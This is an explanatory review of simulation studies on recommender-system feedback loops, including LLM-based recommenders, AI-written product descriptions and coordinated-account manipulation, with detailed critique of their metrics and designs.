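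A raw gap is hard to compare across datasets. The average film has about 217 interactions in the first training set and the average book about 18, so a gap of 50 would be modest for films and very large for books. In a loop, the gap can also grow when the recommendations haven't changed, because injected purchases change the counts. Suppose the simulation adds 100 purchases to each of the grocer's four recommended products, which raises their average popularity to 700, and the system recommends the same four in the next cycle. If the comparison products haven't changed, the gap grows from 350 to 450. A study can avoid this by fixing the popularity counts at the cutoff.

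The fabrication rate is the share of generated attributes or items that don't match the reference data:

fabrication rate = 1 − (generated entries that match the reference ÷ all generated entries)

If a profile describes a user as a 30-year-old female chef and the record lists a 30-year-old female teacher, one of three attributes is wrong, so the rate is 33%. Recommended titles are checked against the catalog, so one nonexistent title in a list of 20 gives a rate of 5%.

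The score depends heavily on the denominator. An earlier version of *Echoes in the Loop*, by Park and colleagues, prints a formula that divides by the size of the reference instead. With the film catalog as the reference, the same list of 20 would score 99.5%, because it leaves out nearly all of the 3,693 films.

Even with the right denominator, the measure counts a reasonable but wrong guess the same as a pure invention. Random guesses about gender would be wrong about half the time and random guesses about occupation nearly always, so the rates for different attributes aren't comparable. For user profiles, the researchers could calculate the rate only for age, gender and occupation, and only in the film data, which record those attributes.

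The inconsistency rate shows how often two runs on identical input give different outputs:

inconsistency rate = outputs that differ between the two runs ÷ outputs compared

If a model infers the ages of four users twice and changes its answer for one of them, the rate of changed answers is 25%. A model that labels every customer "male" would have a rate of 0%, the best possible score. For ranked lists, the rate also depends on the unit compared. If one title in a list of 20 changes, the rate is 5% when researchers compare titles and 100% when they compare whole lists.

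The last measure is the distance between group centers. A recommender represents each user and item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar users similar numbers. Park and colleagues take the embeddings from the final cycle and apply *k*-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of compact groups, here two. They keep those group labels, trace the same users back through earlier cycles, and calculate the straight-line distance between the two groups' average positions, *a* and *b*:

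distance = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …)

They interpret a growing distance as polarization. But because the labels come from the final cycle, the distance can grow even when the population is no more divided than before. In this invented example, each embedding is a single number:

| User | First cycle | Final cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 9 |
| Dev | 10 | 10 |

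In the final cycle, *k*-means puts Ana and Ben in one group and Chloe and Dev in the other. The groups' centers are 0.5 and 9.5, a distance of 9. In the first cycle, the centers of these same groups were 4.5 and 5.5, a distance of 1. The distance grew ninefold only because Ben and Chloe swapped places. In both cycles, two users are near 0 and two are near 10, so running *k*-means separately in each cycle would give a distance of 9 both times.

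The method also splits every population into two groups, even one with no natural division. If retraining doubled every number in the embeddings, the distance would double too, though in many recommenders no ranking would change. Park and colleagues run a conventional recommender through the same procedure, which is a partial safeguard because the choice of labels favors a rising distance in both systems.

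### Choices that every study has to state

Two other simulations are designed differently from EchoTrace, though neither tests a language model. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates where people in four US metropolitan areas go to eat. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates shopping on Amazon and listening on the music service Last.fm.

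| Choice | Park and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Barlacchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Films, books, local businesses | GPS records of visits | Purchases, music listening |
| Length of cycle | One fifth of the time after the cutoff | One week, for about three years | One month, for two years |
| Response rule | User accepts every injected item | User picks from up to 20 suggestions | User picks from 20 suggestions or chooses independently |
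| Update rule | All data so far | Last four months | All data at first, later the last 12 months plus the initial data |
| Share driven by the model | 0.5 and 1 | 1, with lower values tested in Boston | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 |
| Comparison | Conventional recommender | Same algorithm, never retrained; real visits | Users who ignore recommendations |

The starting data may already contain a feedback loop. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) shows that the films people rate on MovieLens depend heavily on what the site's recommender shows them. The popularity gap for films therefore compares a new recommender with people whom an old recommender had already influenced. The timing of ratings is also a problem, because 49% of users from 2015 to 2018 entered all their ratings within a single day, often for films they had seen long before. The data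 in EchoTrace are older and come from an earlier version of the site, but if users then behaved similarly, a replay reproduces when people rated films rather than when they watched them. Barlacchi and colleagues excluded rating data because ratings are one-off judgments, not repeated consumption.

A short run, such as the five cycles in EchoTrace, can show an early trend but not whether it will level off or keep growing without limit. In Hardt's equation, the grocer's sales forecast eventually settles with feedback of 0.9 but not with 1.1. After five rounds, the two forecasts are 0.8 and 1.2 jars, and both are still rising. Weng and colleagues found that the share of Boston food venues without any simulated visitors was still growing in the third year of weekly retraining.

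The rule for how simulated users respond determines whether they can correct the system. In EchoTrace, a customer "buys" a terrible recommendation as readily as a good one, so the system never learns from a refusal. This suits a stress test, but it leaves out feedback that might stop a real loop. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes an alternative in which language models play the users and respond to what they see before each retraining. The restaurant simulation falls between the two because diners choose among the suggestions, but with probabilities that follow the algorithm's own scores.

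Weng and colleagues' update rule directly affects their main outcome, because their system learns only from the last four months and a venue that nobody visits in that time drops out of the recommendations. A system that kept its whole history would still have some data on the venue, but the large amount of old data would dilute each new cycle and could make a harmful loop look mild.

Testing only two shares of model-driven data can miss what happens between or below them. Barlacchi and colleagues found that, for most algorithms, listening on Last.fm was most concentrated on popular artists at intermediate shares, so a study that tested only shares of 0 and 1 would have missed the peak.

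Comparison arms are the runs against which researchers judge the loop, and the choice of arm determines what they can conclude. EchoTrace compares its LLM-augmented systems with LightGCN, a recommender without a language model, in the same loop. This can show whether the LLM-augmented systems behave differently, but not whether the loop made either kind worse. Testing that would require a run at α = 0, with retraining on real purchases alone, which Park and colleagues did not include. The popularity gap is measured against real purchases, which also change from period to period, so without the α = 0 run it is hard to separate the effect of the loop from a change in people's habits.

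Weng and colleagues isolate retraining by running each algorithm a second time without ever updating it. If *U*ᵢₙ is the share of venues without visitors when the algorithm retrains and *U*ₒᵤₜ the share when it doesn't, then

share due to retraining = (*U*ᵢₙ − *U*ₒᵤₜ) / *U*ᵢₙ

If 60% of venues were empty in the run with retraining and 20% in the run without it, retraining would account for two thirds of the loss. The actual share ranged from 55% to 75%. Simulated diners follow recommendations in both runs, so the comparison measures the effect of updating the algorithm, not the effect of having one.

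Including an arm without recommendations can change how a result is interpreted. When Barlacchi and colleagues compared users at the end of two years, Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations spread their listening more evenly. When they tracked each group over time, everyone's consumption became less even, and they concluded that the feedback loop erodes individual diversity. But this happened at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the cause there. The cause may be the rule for independent choices, since it draws 80% of a user's options from general bestsellers and her own past favorites.

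Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and in a loop an early difference enters the training data and may grow. Weng and colleagues and Barlacchi and colleagues each ran their main settings five times. For EchoTrace's representer on the book data, one run of five cycles costs about $612 in fees, so five runs would cost about $3,060. The spread between runs would still reflect only the randomness inside the simulation, because every run uses the same log and the same assumptions about users.

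Researchers should also settle on their measures before they see the results. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce an earlier simulation of whether recommenders make people's choices more alike. The original study paired each user with the most similar other user, measured how much their choices overlapped, and compared that overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes. It chose the pairs using the algorithm's current representation of users, which changes with each retraining, but Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that it used users' true tastes, which stay the same.

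The two versions differed by one line in hundreds of lines of code. With the original pairs, every recommender made people more alike than the ideal one did, but with the stable pairs, two common types of algorithm made them less alike. Both definitions are reasonable, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the curves could have supported either conclusion. Although the original paper described its methods in detail, Winecoff and colleagues needed months of trial and error to reproduce it and one other simulation.

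## What the replay simulation found for films, books and local businesses

Park and colleagues found that the language models in EchoTrace made many errors from the first cycle. Most error rates barely changed over five cycles, even when simulated users accepted every recommendation. The popularity gap and the distance between groups of users grew, but the methods used to calculate them can produce growth even when nobody's recommendations or tastes have changed.

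### Guessing who someone is from a list of films

The representer read the histories of 5,400 film users and wrote a profile of each, including guesses at the user's occupation, age and gender. The researchers checked these guesses against MovieLens records. Occupation did not match in 93.16% of profiles, age in 73.68% and gender in 25.35%.

The full public version of the dataset sorts its 6,040 users into 21 occupations and seven age bands. About 72% are men, about 35% are between 25 and 34, and about 13% are students, the most common occupation. As a baseline for these rates, the third column below shows how often a program would be wrong if it gave everyone those three labels without reading any histories.

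| Attribute | Language model wrong | Same label for everyone wrong | Model's answer changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.16% | about 87% | 15.38% |
| Age | 73.68% | about 65% | 21.09% |
| Gender | 25.35% | about 28% | 1.68% |

The model seems to have done worse than guessing the same answer for every user on occupation and age, and only slightly better on gender. The comparison is approximate because EchoTrace leaves out some of the 6,040 users.

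Many of the wrong occupations were "film critic", which is not one of the 21 options. The model apparently inferred this job from a person's long list of films, although everyone in the dataset has such a list. Restricting the model to the 21 options would have prevented this error, but it could still have chosen the wrong occupation from among them.

The model labeled 85.9% of the film users male. If 72% of the 5,400 were men, and every profile said either "male" or "female", the model must have labeled at least about half of the women male. It labeled only 12.4% of the book profiles male, but the Amazon records don't include gender, so the number of wrong labels is unknown.

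Profiles also listed what people liked and disliked, and the dislikes were much less stable. When the researchers ran the model twice on identical film histories, disliked genres changed in 14.27% of cases and liked genres in 4%. For books, the figures were 14.71% for disliked categories and 3.31% for liked ones. A purchase history contains far less evidence of what someone dislikes than of what she likes, so the model has to guess her dislikes. A wrong dislike may also be harder to correct. If the grocer's model wrongly lists fish as a dislike, the page may stop offering it, and the customer then has few chances to correct the profile by buying fish.

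The augmenter, which invents preferences between products, had a related problem. Its artificial choices favored a narrow set of popular genres and categories.

### What reached the recommendation lists

In the first cycle, the systems built on the augmenter and the representer both recommended items that were more popular than the items people had actually consumed. The third system, A-LLMRec, left the popularity gap about the same or slightly reduced it.

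Park and colleagues suggest that A-LLMRec did so because it invented titles. Invented titles made up 4.07% of its ranked lists for films and 7.40% for books, and the highest share in any dataset was 13.14%. But they can explain only a small reduction in average past interactions. Suppose the real titles on a list average 600 past interactions. If 4% of the entries are invented and have no interactions, the average drops to about 576. That would cancel a small gap but not a large one, and invented titles would have no effect if the calculation excludes them. Recalculating the gap for real titles alone would show whether the explanation is right.

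Some of the "fabrications" are closer to typing errors. One film entry was "rst of all (2000)", apparently a scrap of a sentence. One book entry was "Hyperion (Hyperspace)", a real novel's title with a strange ending added. Looser matching against the catalog might link entries like the book example to real titles.

The fabrication rate also depends on how EchoTrace uses A-LLMRec. Kim and colleagues tested A-LLMRec by having it pick one title from a list of 20, whereas EchoTrace has it write titles freely. A shop could avoid most invented titles by having the model pick from a list or by deleting any title that isn't in the catalog. Invented titles would probably not get into a real shop's purchase log, because customers can't buy a product that doesn't exist. A false profile can still affect the log, because it can lead to purchases of real products.

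### Five cycles later

These are the results at α = 1, the stress test:

| Measure | Data | First cycle | Fifth cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong occupation | Films | 93.42% | 93.12% |
| Wrong age | Films | 73.68% | 73.83% |
| Wrong gender | Films | 25.35% | 25.57% |
| Age changed on a second run | Films | 21.09% | 21.40% |
| Liked genres changed on a second run | Films | 4.00% | 4.42% |
| Profiles labeled male | Films | 85.9% | 86.8% |
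| Profiles labeled male | Books | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Distance between user groups | Films | 3.73 | 9.29 |
| Distance between item groups | Films | 1.09 | 2.09 |

The first five rows show persistence. The rate of wrong occupations even fell slightly. Park and colleagues give two starting values for that rate, 93.16% and 93.42%, which differ by nearly as much as the rate changed over the whole run. None of the figures has an error bar, and without repeated runs, changes this small can't be distinguished from chance.

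The profiles became hardly any less accurate when the simulation replaced every new choice with a recommendation, which is fairly reassuring. This is probably because nobody retrained the language model that wrote them. It made the same kinds of guesses from a list of recommended films as from a list of chosen ones. The result might be different for a company that trains its language model on profiles the model wrote earlier.

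The gender figures are harder to dismiss. In both datasets, the share moved toward the label that was already more common, as expected from amplification. For films, the shift of 0.9 points is about 49 people, if the percentages refer to all 5,400. Running the model twice on the same histories changes about 91 gender labels, but if those changes are equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel out and the net difference is usually below 20. So the shift is probably more than the model's ordinary inconsistency. But people's real viewing might have moved the labels just as far without the loop, and Park and colleagues have no run at α = 0 to check this.

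The popularity gap widened between the first and last cycles for all three systems. The injected items could account for part of this by raising the popularity counts, especially for books, whose log can almost double by the end of a run. Even with the counts fixed at the cutoff, measuring how much of the growth is due to the loop would require an α = 0 run.

The people in the film simulation were also unusual. In later MovieLens data, Fan and colleagues found that more than 85% of users entered all their ratings within five days. If the earlier users behaved similarly, the 1,143 who were active both before and after the cutoff were a committed minority, and most visitors would never have gone through a second cycle.

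### Are the groups really moving apart?

The largest change in the table is in A-LLMRec, where the distance between the two user groups grew about two and a half times. Park and colleagues interpret this as polarization. When they ran LightGCN, the conventional recommender, through the same loop, the groups separated much less or not at all. They conclude from this that language models can cause "qualitatively distinct structural effects" rather than only strengthening the familiar ones.

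The groups come from the final cycle, so the distance can also grow when users merely change places, as in the example of Ben and Chloe. Statisticians call a version of this problem double dipping, which means using the same data to find groups and then to show that they differ. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that a clustering method forces differences between groups by the way it divides the data, even if the population has no real divisions. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) shows that ordinary tests then report too many false differences, and it offers a corrected test. That test is for a difference between groups at one point in time, but EchoTrace's claim is about growth in the distance over time.

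A small calculation shows how much growth the method can produce unaided. Suppose users are spread along a line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with no separate groups at all. Splitting them into two by *k*-means puts the dividing line in the middle and the two centers about 1.6 apart. Now suppose that the spread was exactly the same in the first cycle but that individual users have since changed places, so that the correlation between their first and final positions is *r*. The people who ended up on the right were then, on average, less far to the right at the start, and the first distance between the same two groups was

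first distance = *r* × final distance

With *r* = 0.4, the distance grows 2.5 times, from 0.64 to 1.6, even though the population is no more divided at the end than at the beginning. EchoTrace found about the same proportional growth for users, from 3.73 to 9.29. An *r* of 0.52 would be enough to produce the growth it found for the item groups.

This doesn't prove that A-LLMRec's users failed to polarize. It means that the reported distances can't distinguish polarization from reshuffling.

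The choice of labels favored growth for LightGCN too, but the size of that effect depends on how much users change position. If LightGCN's users mostly stay in place, for example with an *r* of 0.95, the distance would rise only from 1.52 to 1.6. A flat line for LightGCN could therefore mean that its representation of each user is more stable, and there are reasons unrelated to language models to expect this.

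A-LLMRec takes its representation of each user from another recommender, SASRec by default. SASRec predicts a person's next item from the sequence of their earlier ones, while LightGCN learns from the whole network of who chose what and ignores the order. In the released code, *A-LLMRec*, SASRec uses at most the 50 latest items. The 1,143 film users received 104,540 recommendations in all, or about 18 each per cycle, so after three cycles injected items would fill the average user's 50-item window. LightGCN would still use all the older ratings, of which the average film user had nearly 150.

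The order of the injected items is also artificial, because EchoTrace gives every item injected in a cycle the same timestamp. That could disturb SASRec but would make no difference to LightGCN. (The real film log may have a milder form of this problem. Fan and colleagues found that 7.53% of later MovieLens ratings shared a timestamp with another rating by the same person.)

SASRec on its own would therefore be a much closer comparison than LightGCN. Results from Kim and colleagues show how much of A-LLMRec's ability comes from SASRec. On Amazon film data, A-LLMRec picked the right title out of 20 in 62.4% of cases, and SASRec alone did so in 61.5%. The language model without SASRec's information was right in 1.2% of cases, which is worse than random guessing. If SASRec alone showed the same separation in the loop, the language model would probably not be the cause.

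To settle the question, researchers could run A-LLMRec and SASRec several times each, at α = 0 and α = 1, and find the groups again in every cycle. They would also have to divide the distance between the groups by the spread within them, so that stretching the scale doesn't count as polarization. If the separation still grew in A-LLMRec at α = 1, and grew less in the other runs, Park and colleagues would be right. Tracking the groups found in the first cycle would not be a fair test, because it would bias the result toward a shrinking distance for the same reason that the present method biases it toward a growing one.

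### Attention to injected items

Park and colleagues also examined which items the language model relied on, using its attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of the rest. At α = 1, injected items received the most attention for 86% to 92% of users. This looks like a strong sign that the system has begun to rely on its own output.

But the figure could be high even if the model gave injected items no special attention. The released code for A-LLMRec includes only a user's ten latest items in the prompt. If EchoTrace kept that limit, a film user with 18 new items per cycle would have only injected items in her prompt after one cycle, so one of them would always get the most attention. Book users received only about 14 recommendations each over the whole run, so their prompts would fill up more slowly, but by the end the average book user's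 prompt would also contain only injected items.

At α = 0.5, when about half of the new items are real, the attention figure fell to between 45% and 65%, roughly what one would expect if the model treated both kinds alike. So the attention results may only reflect how many injected items were in the prompt. A fair comparison would report the injected items' share of attention next to their share of the list. It should also vary the order, because an item's position may affect how much weight a language model gives it.

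### What keeping real interactions does

Recall is the share of the items a person actually consumed that appear in the system's recommendations. At α = 1, recall fell by up to 6.19%. If that is a relative change, a recall of 10% would fall to about 9.4%.

Injected items may have misled the system, but a simpler possible explanation is that its data went out of date. At α = 1 the system receives no new information about real people after the cutoff. Tastes change and new books come out, so its recommendations would become less accurate over time even if nothing were injected. To show that retraining on recommendations is worse than not retraining, EchoTrace would need a comparison system that is never updated, like the one in Weng and colleagues' restaurant simulation.

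In the α = 0.5 runs, recall rose by 23.74%, which suggests that a system can improve over several cycles while half of its new data comes from its own recommendations. This fits Hardt's theorem, in which a steady supply of independent data stops early errors from becoming permanent.

Despite this result, the injected half may still have been harmful. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 replaces half of the injected items with real ones, so the gain may come entirely from the fresh real data, and recall might have risen further at α = 0. An additional arm could test for harm by keeping the real half and injecting nothing. If recall were higher there than at α = 0.5, that would mean the injected items lower recall and the real ones offset the loss.

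A live company would also find it harder to obtain such data. In the simulation, the real half consists of choices people made without seeing the system's recommendations. The grocer's customers all see the page, so even the products they search for may be ones they first noticed there. Real customers ignore many recommendations, and no setting of α can represent this. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* simulates users who can respond to what they see, and it reaches a different result.

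Park and colleagues also ran the simulation with other language models, which helps separate effects specific to one old model from more general ones. But these runs used the same logs, acceptance rule and measures, so the problems with the final-cycle groups and the missing α = 0 run remain. Adding the missing runs for A-LLMRec would cost nothing in model fees.

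## Simulations in which artificial users choose what to accept

Unlike EchoTrace's simulated users, who accept every recommendation, the artificial users in other simulations pick from a list. Their choices may come from a fixed formula or from a language model playing the user.

### Users who follow a formula

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran an early simulation of this kind on about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender gave every user a ranked list of films, the user accepted one, and the researchers retrained the recommender with the new rating included. The chance of accepting a film depended only on its position in the list:

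chance of acceptance ∝ e^(−*c* × rank)

If *c* is 0.5, a user is about 1.6 times as likely to pick the first film as the second, and about 7 times as likely to pick the first as the fifth. Users' tastes affect their choices only through the ranking, so those tastes can't correct a bad ranking.

The researchers tested three algorithms. One matched users with similar ratings, one (called BPR) learned by comparing films a user had chosen with films they hadn't, and one recommended the most popular unseen films to everyone. All three recommended increasingly popular films over the rounds, and BPR's recommendations changed fastest. The mix of genres in women's profiles moved toward that of the whole population, where men had supplied 75% of the original ratings. Women's profiles also moved further from their starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues point out that this is a change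 in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

They also explain the rise in popularity with a short calculation. If the recommended films have θ more ratings than the average film in the data, adding *K* of them to a dataset of *D* ratings raises the average popularity by about

*K*θ / (*D* + *K*)

Here *K* is at most 6,040 and *D* is about a million, so each round passes on about 0.6% of the difference. The next model is trained on slightly more popular films and recommends still more popular ones. The argument depends on recommendations always being more popular than the data, which is plausible for these algorithms but not for every recommender. The simulation also has no comparison group of users who choose for themselves, so it can't establish amplification.

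(The printed formula for users' ratings looks wrong, too. For a user who averages 3.6 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and a film that averages 3.2, it gives 6.8 stars before random noise, which the simulation cuts to 5. Nearly every accepted film would get the top rating. This affects only the algorithm that uses ratings.)

### Users played by a language model

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* introduced a more elaborate simulation, RecLoop, in June 2026. An "information cocoon" is the shrinking range of content a person sees as a system keeps serving her apparent interests. RecLoop uses a language model, Qwen3-8B, to simulate 4,905 Amazon customers who buy office products and 19,412 who buy toys and games.

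Before the first cycle, the language model reads a customer's real purchase history and writes a first-person profile of her interests, habits and motives. In each cycle, the recommender offers her five products. The language model receives her profile, the product descriptions, and her choices and reasons from the last five cycles. It must pick one product and give a reason. Once every customer has chosen, the researchers retrain the recommender. Every fifth cycle, the language model also reviews the customer's whole simulated history and updates her profile, using the original profile as an anchor.

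A RecLoop customer can therefore prefer one product to another, but she can't reject all five. She also buys one product per cycle, whether the real customer buys often or rarely. The average office customer starts with about 11 real purchases and makes 15 simulated ones, so about 58% of the office data are simulated by the end, compared with about 63% for toys. RecLoop adds no real purchases after the start, so in this respect it resembles EchoTrace at α = 1.

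The researchers compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. A conventional recommender gives each product its own identifier and scores the products one by one. A generative recommender represents each product as a short series of codes and recommends a product by generating its codes in order. The first code usually stands for a broad group of products, and the later codes narrow it down.

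Overlap is the number of products that two customers' lists share, divided by the number of different products across both lists. Two lists of five that share one product have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the system distributes exposure among products. It ranges from 0, if every product appears equally often, to nearly 1, if a few products account for almost all appearances.

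| | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, office products, cycle 15 | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Overlap, toys, cycle 15 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini, toys, cycle 1 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| Gini, toys, cycle 15 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

The researchers conclude that generative recommenders generally narrow exposure less than conventional ones. The results for office products support this, since customers' lists overlapped least under the two generative systems. The variety of categories on each customer's list fell in nearly every test, and at first it fell fastest under the conventional systems.

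The results for toys are less convincing. The overlap between OneRec's lists peaked at 0.103 in the fourth cycle and then fell, but it still ended higher than for either conventional recommender. Inequality of exposure grew much faster under the conventional systems, but it started so high under the generative ones that it was still higher there at the end. A company worried about the trend might prefer OneRec to SASRec, but the maker of an obscure toy would probably have been better off with Mamba4Rec throughout.

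The comparison also leaves out accuracy. A recommender that chose products at random would produce very little overlap and a wide variety of categories, so some of the generative systems' advantage could come from less accurate recommendations. Like EchoTrace, RecLoop has no run without the loop. It also ran each setup only once and did not calibrate the artificial customers against real behavior on the same data.

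### Narrowing inside the model

A generative recommender's codes can be used to see where variety disappears. For TIGER on office products, the variety of first codes on a customer's list fell by 53.6% over the 15 cycles, second codes by 40.4%, and third codes by only 13.4%. The ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of all recommendations at the start and 86.6% at the end. Customers could still see different staplers, but the system sent most customers to the same few broad groups. OneRec's losses were smaller and more even, between 13% and 19% for each code.

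The effect of the loop also depends on how engineers create the codes. Semantic codes come from the text of product titles and descriptions, while collaborative codes come from patterns in who bought what. Neither method is safer in general. On office products, TIGER lost many more of its finest codes with collaborative coding than with semantic coding. The researchers suggest that purchase patterns place bestsellers close together, and the loop then reinforces this concentration. But OneRec showed little difference between the two methods on office products, and on toys it lost less variety in its finer codes with collaborative coding.

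The researchers tested OneRec with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each of the three positions in a code can take 256 values. In the last cycle for toys, the largest model still used 129, 241 and 233 of these values, compared with 63, 119 and 70 for the smallest. A larger model may have enough capacity to keep rare combinations available even when they hardly appear in new data. However, model size made less difference for office products, and even the largest of these models is small by late-2026 standards.

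### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Each person's choices can become more varied while the choices of the whole group become less varied, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose Ana buys seven bags of rice and one block of tofu each month, and Ben buys seven cartons of milk and one bag of apples. After they start following recommendations, each buys four bags of coffee and four bottles of vitamins instead. Each now divides purchases more evenly, but together they buy two products instead of four.

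Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, looked for this paradox in a two-year simulation of 2,191 Amazon customers. A simulated customer follows a recommendation with a set probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The researchers compared adoption rates and found the paradox for most recommenders. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the Gini coefficient of individual customers' purchases fell by 11% to 35%. With LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular product categories, the Gini coefficient of total sales rose by 28% and customers' purchases became 110% more similar. NeuMF, the most accurate system in the test, left the inequality of total sales roughly unchanged and made customers up to 33% less similar.

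The individual measure can be misleading because it covers only the products a person has bought, so a lower Gini coefficient means more even consumption but not necessarily a wider range. Ana's original purchases have a coefficient of 0.375. Splitting them evenly between two products would lower it to 0, the best possible score, but so would buying eight bags of rice and nothing else.

In their 2026 follow-up, Barlacchi and colleagues found that one algorithm, SpectralCF, made music listening on Last.fm more even but hardly changed the range of music people played. The most popular tracks gained almost no new listeners, and people mostly shifted their listening among music they already played.

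The evidence for collective concentration is stronger, at least for shopping. With SpectralCF on Amazon data, the Gini coefficient of total sales was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, increased by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. This is amplification in the strict sense, within the assumptions of the simulation. The amplification slowed over the two years, which suggests that concentration approaches a limit. On Last.fm, concentration changed much less with adoption, and users' similarity rose by at most about 15%.

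### Why RecLoop and EchoTrace can both be right

EchoTrace's results seem to count against recommenders that use language models, while RecLoop's seem to favor generative ones. But the two simulations ask different questions:

| | EchoTrace | RecLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | Language models that invent data, write profiles or write out titles | Recommenders that write product codes |
| Users' response | Accept every recommended item | Choose one of five |
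| Cycles | 5 | 15 |
| Conventional comparison | LightGCN | SASRec and Mamba4Rec |
| Main measures | Popularity gap, fabrication, inconsistency, distance between groups | Variety per user, overlap between users, concentration |

RecLoop doesn't measure fabrication, and its rules prevent users from picking a nonexistent product. EchoTrace doesn't measure the variety on each user's list. If two groups of users moved apart, EchoTrace would count that as polarization even if every list stayed varied and different from the others, which RecLoop would count as a good result.

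The conventional recommenders also differ in ways that could explain much of the apparent conflict. A-LLMRec, whose user groups moved apart in EchoTrace, builds on SASRec, the recommender that made RecLoop's office customers most alike. The results of both simulations may therefore reflect large changes under SASRec. LightGCN, whose groups hardly separated in EchoTrace, made customers much more similar in Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation. If it did the same in EchoTrace, its groups may have stayed close because it recommended the same bestsellers to everyone, which would also be unhealthy. Researchers could check by running all these recommenders in both EchoTrace and RecLoop with one set of measures.

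### When the products' descriptions come from AI

A language model can also affect the feedback loop by writing the descriptions of recommended items. *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite the descriptions of Amazon health, beauty and sports products without changing their meaning. The catalog then listed each product twice, once with the human description and once with the AI version. The study tested whether recommenders would rank one version above the other, a tendency known as source bias.

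Most of the recommenders favored AI-written product descriptions, even though they had trained only on human text. In a small check with 50 examples from each product category, human judges did not favor the AI text. One explanation Zhou and colleagues cite is that AI text is more predictable, which suits the older language models that recommenders use to turn descriptions into numbers.

They measured the bias as the ranking score for human versions minus the score for AI versions, divided by the average of the two. A negative number means that the recommender favored AI text. At −37%, the AI versions' score is about one and a half times the human versions' score, and at −120% it is four times as high. These are the results for health products:

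| Recommender | Before the loop | In the loop | In the loop, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | −17% | −122% | −5% |
| SASRec | −37% | −122% | +5% |
| BERT4Rec | −15% | −109% | +13% |
| LRURec | +5% | −120% | −8% |

The researchers first replaced part of each user's history with AI-generated versions and left the recommender unchanged. The more AI text a history contained, the more the recommender favored AI text. They then ran the full loop for 10 rounds. In each round, they simulated clicks, retrained the recommender on them, and adjusted the share of AI text in users' histories to match the clicks. The bias toward AI text grew in each round until it leveled off. It also appeared when a recommender had initially favored human text.

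The chance that a user looks at an item generally falls with its rank, but in the main test the researchers made this fall infinitely steep, so users saw only the first item. A tiny advantage for the AI version could therefore give it every click. Three click models that learn from data gave similar results, with even stronger amplification, so the result doesn't depend on this extreme rule alone.

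Accuracy also fell between the first round and the twentieth in all 12 combinations of recommender and product category. The largest drop was from 60.2 to 43.7 on a ranking score out of 100, and the smallest was from 40.3 to 37.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing share of AI text, but the design allows another explanation. They write that users click only on relevant items, but in the printed algorithm, clicks depend only on an item's position. If the program followed the printed algorithm, each new model was trained on its predecessor's top picks instead of real purchases, and accuracy would probably have fallen even with a catalog of purely human text. Running the simulation with such a catalog would show whether it did.

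The proposed correction uses a language model to rewrite every description in the training data, whether a human or an AI wrote the original. Training then penalizes the recommender whenever it scores an original and its rewrite differently. A second penalty does the same for users' histories. The method doesn't need to identify AI text, so it still works when authorship is unknown. Earlier corrections shifted the recommender toward human text and, over repeated rounds, went too far. The new one kept the bias within ±13% when several language models had written the AI versions. When ChatGPT had written all of them and Llama 3 did the rewriting, the remaining bias was as large as −29%.

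### Accounts that work together

The biases so far are unintended, but people can also exploit a loop on purpose. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated coordinated accounts that repeatedly interact with a chosen set of items. They measured the share of places those items took on ordinary users' lists and subtracted the share in a matched run with no coordinated activity. The main tests had 200 users, 1,000 items, 30 rounds and ten pairs of runs.

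When the system recommended items at random, coordination had almost no effect. When it ranked items by popularity, the chosen items' share of ordinary users' lists rose by 3 percentage points in the news data, 14 in the film data and 47 in the music data. When the ranking combined popularity with users' interests and other signals, the share rose by 8, 16 and 39 points. These figures measure what users saw, and the simulation can't show whether it persuaded them.

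A test with LightGCN, which the researchers retrained during the simulation, suggests that small campaigns may fail completely. Fake profiles linked a chosen film to popular ones so that the algorithm would treat them as related. At injection rates of up to 15%, ordinary users' lists hardly changed. At 25%, the chosen film gained about 3.5 percentage points, with an increase in all 45 runs. Li and colleagues caution that this threshold applies only to their setup. In the music data, the effect of a fixed number of coordinated accounts also shrank as the number of ordinary users grew.

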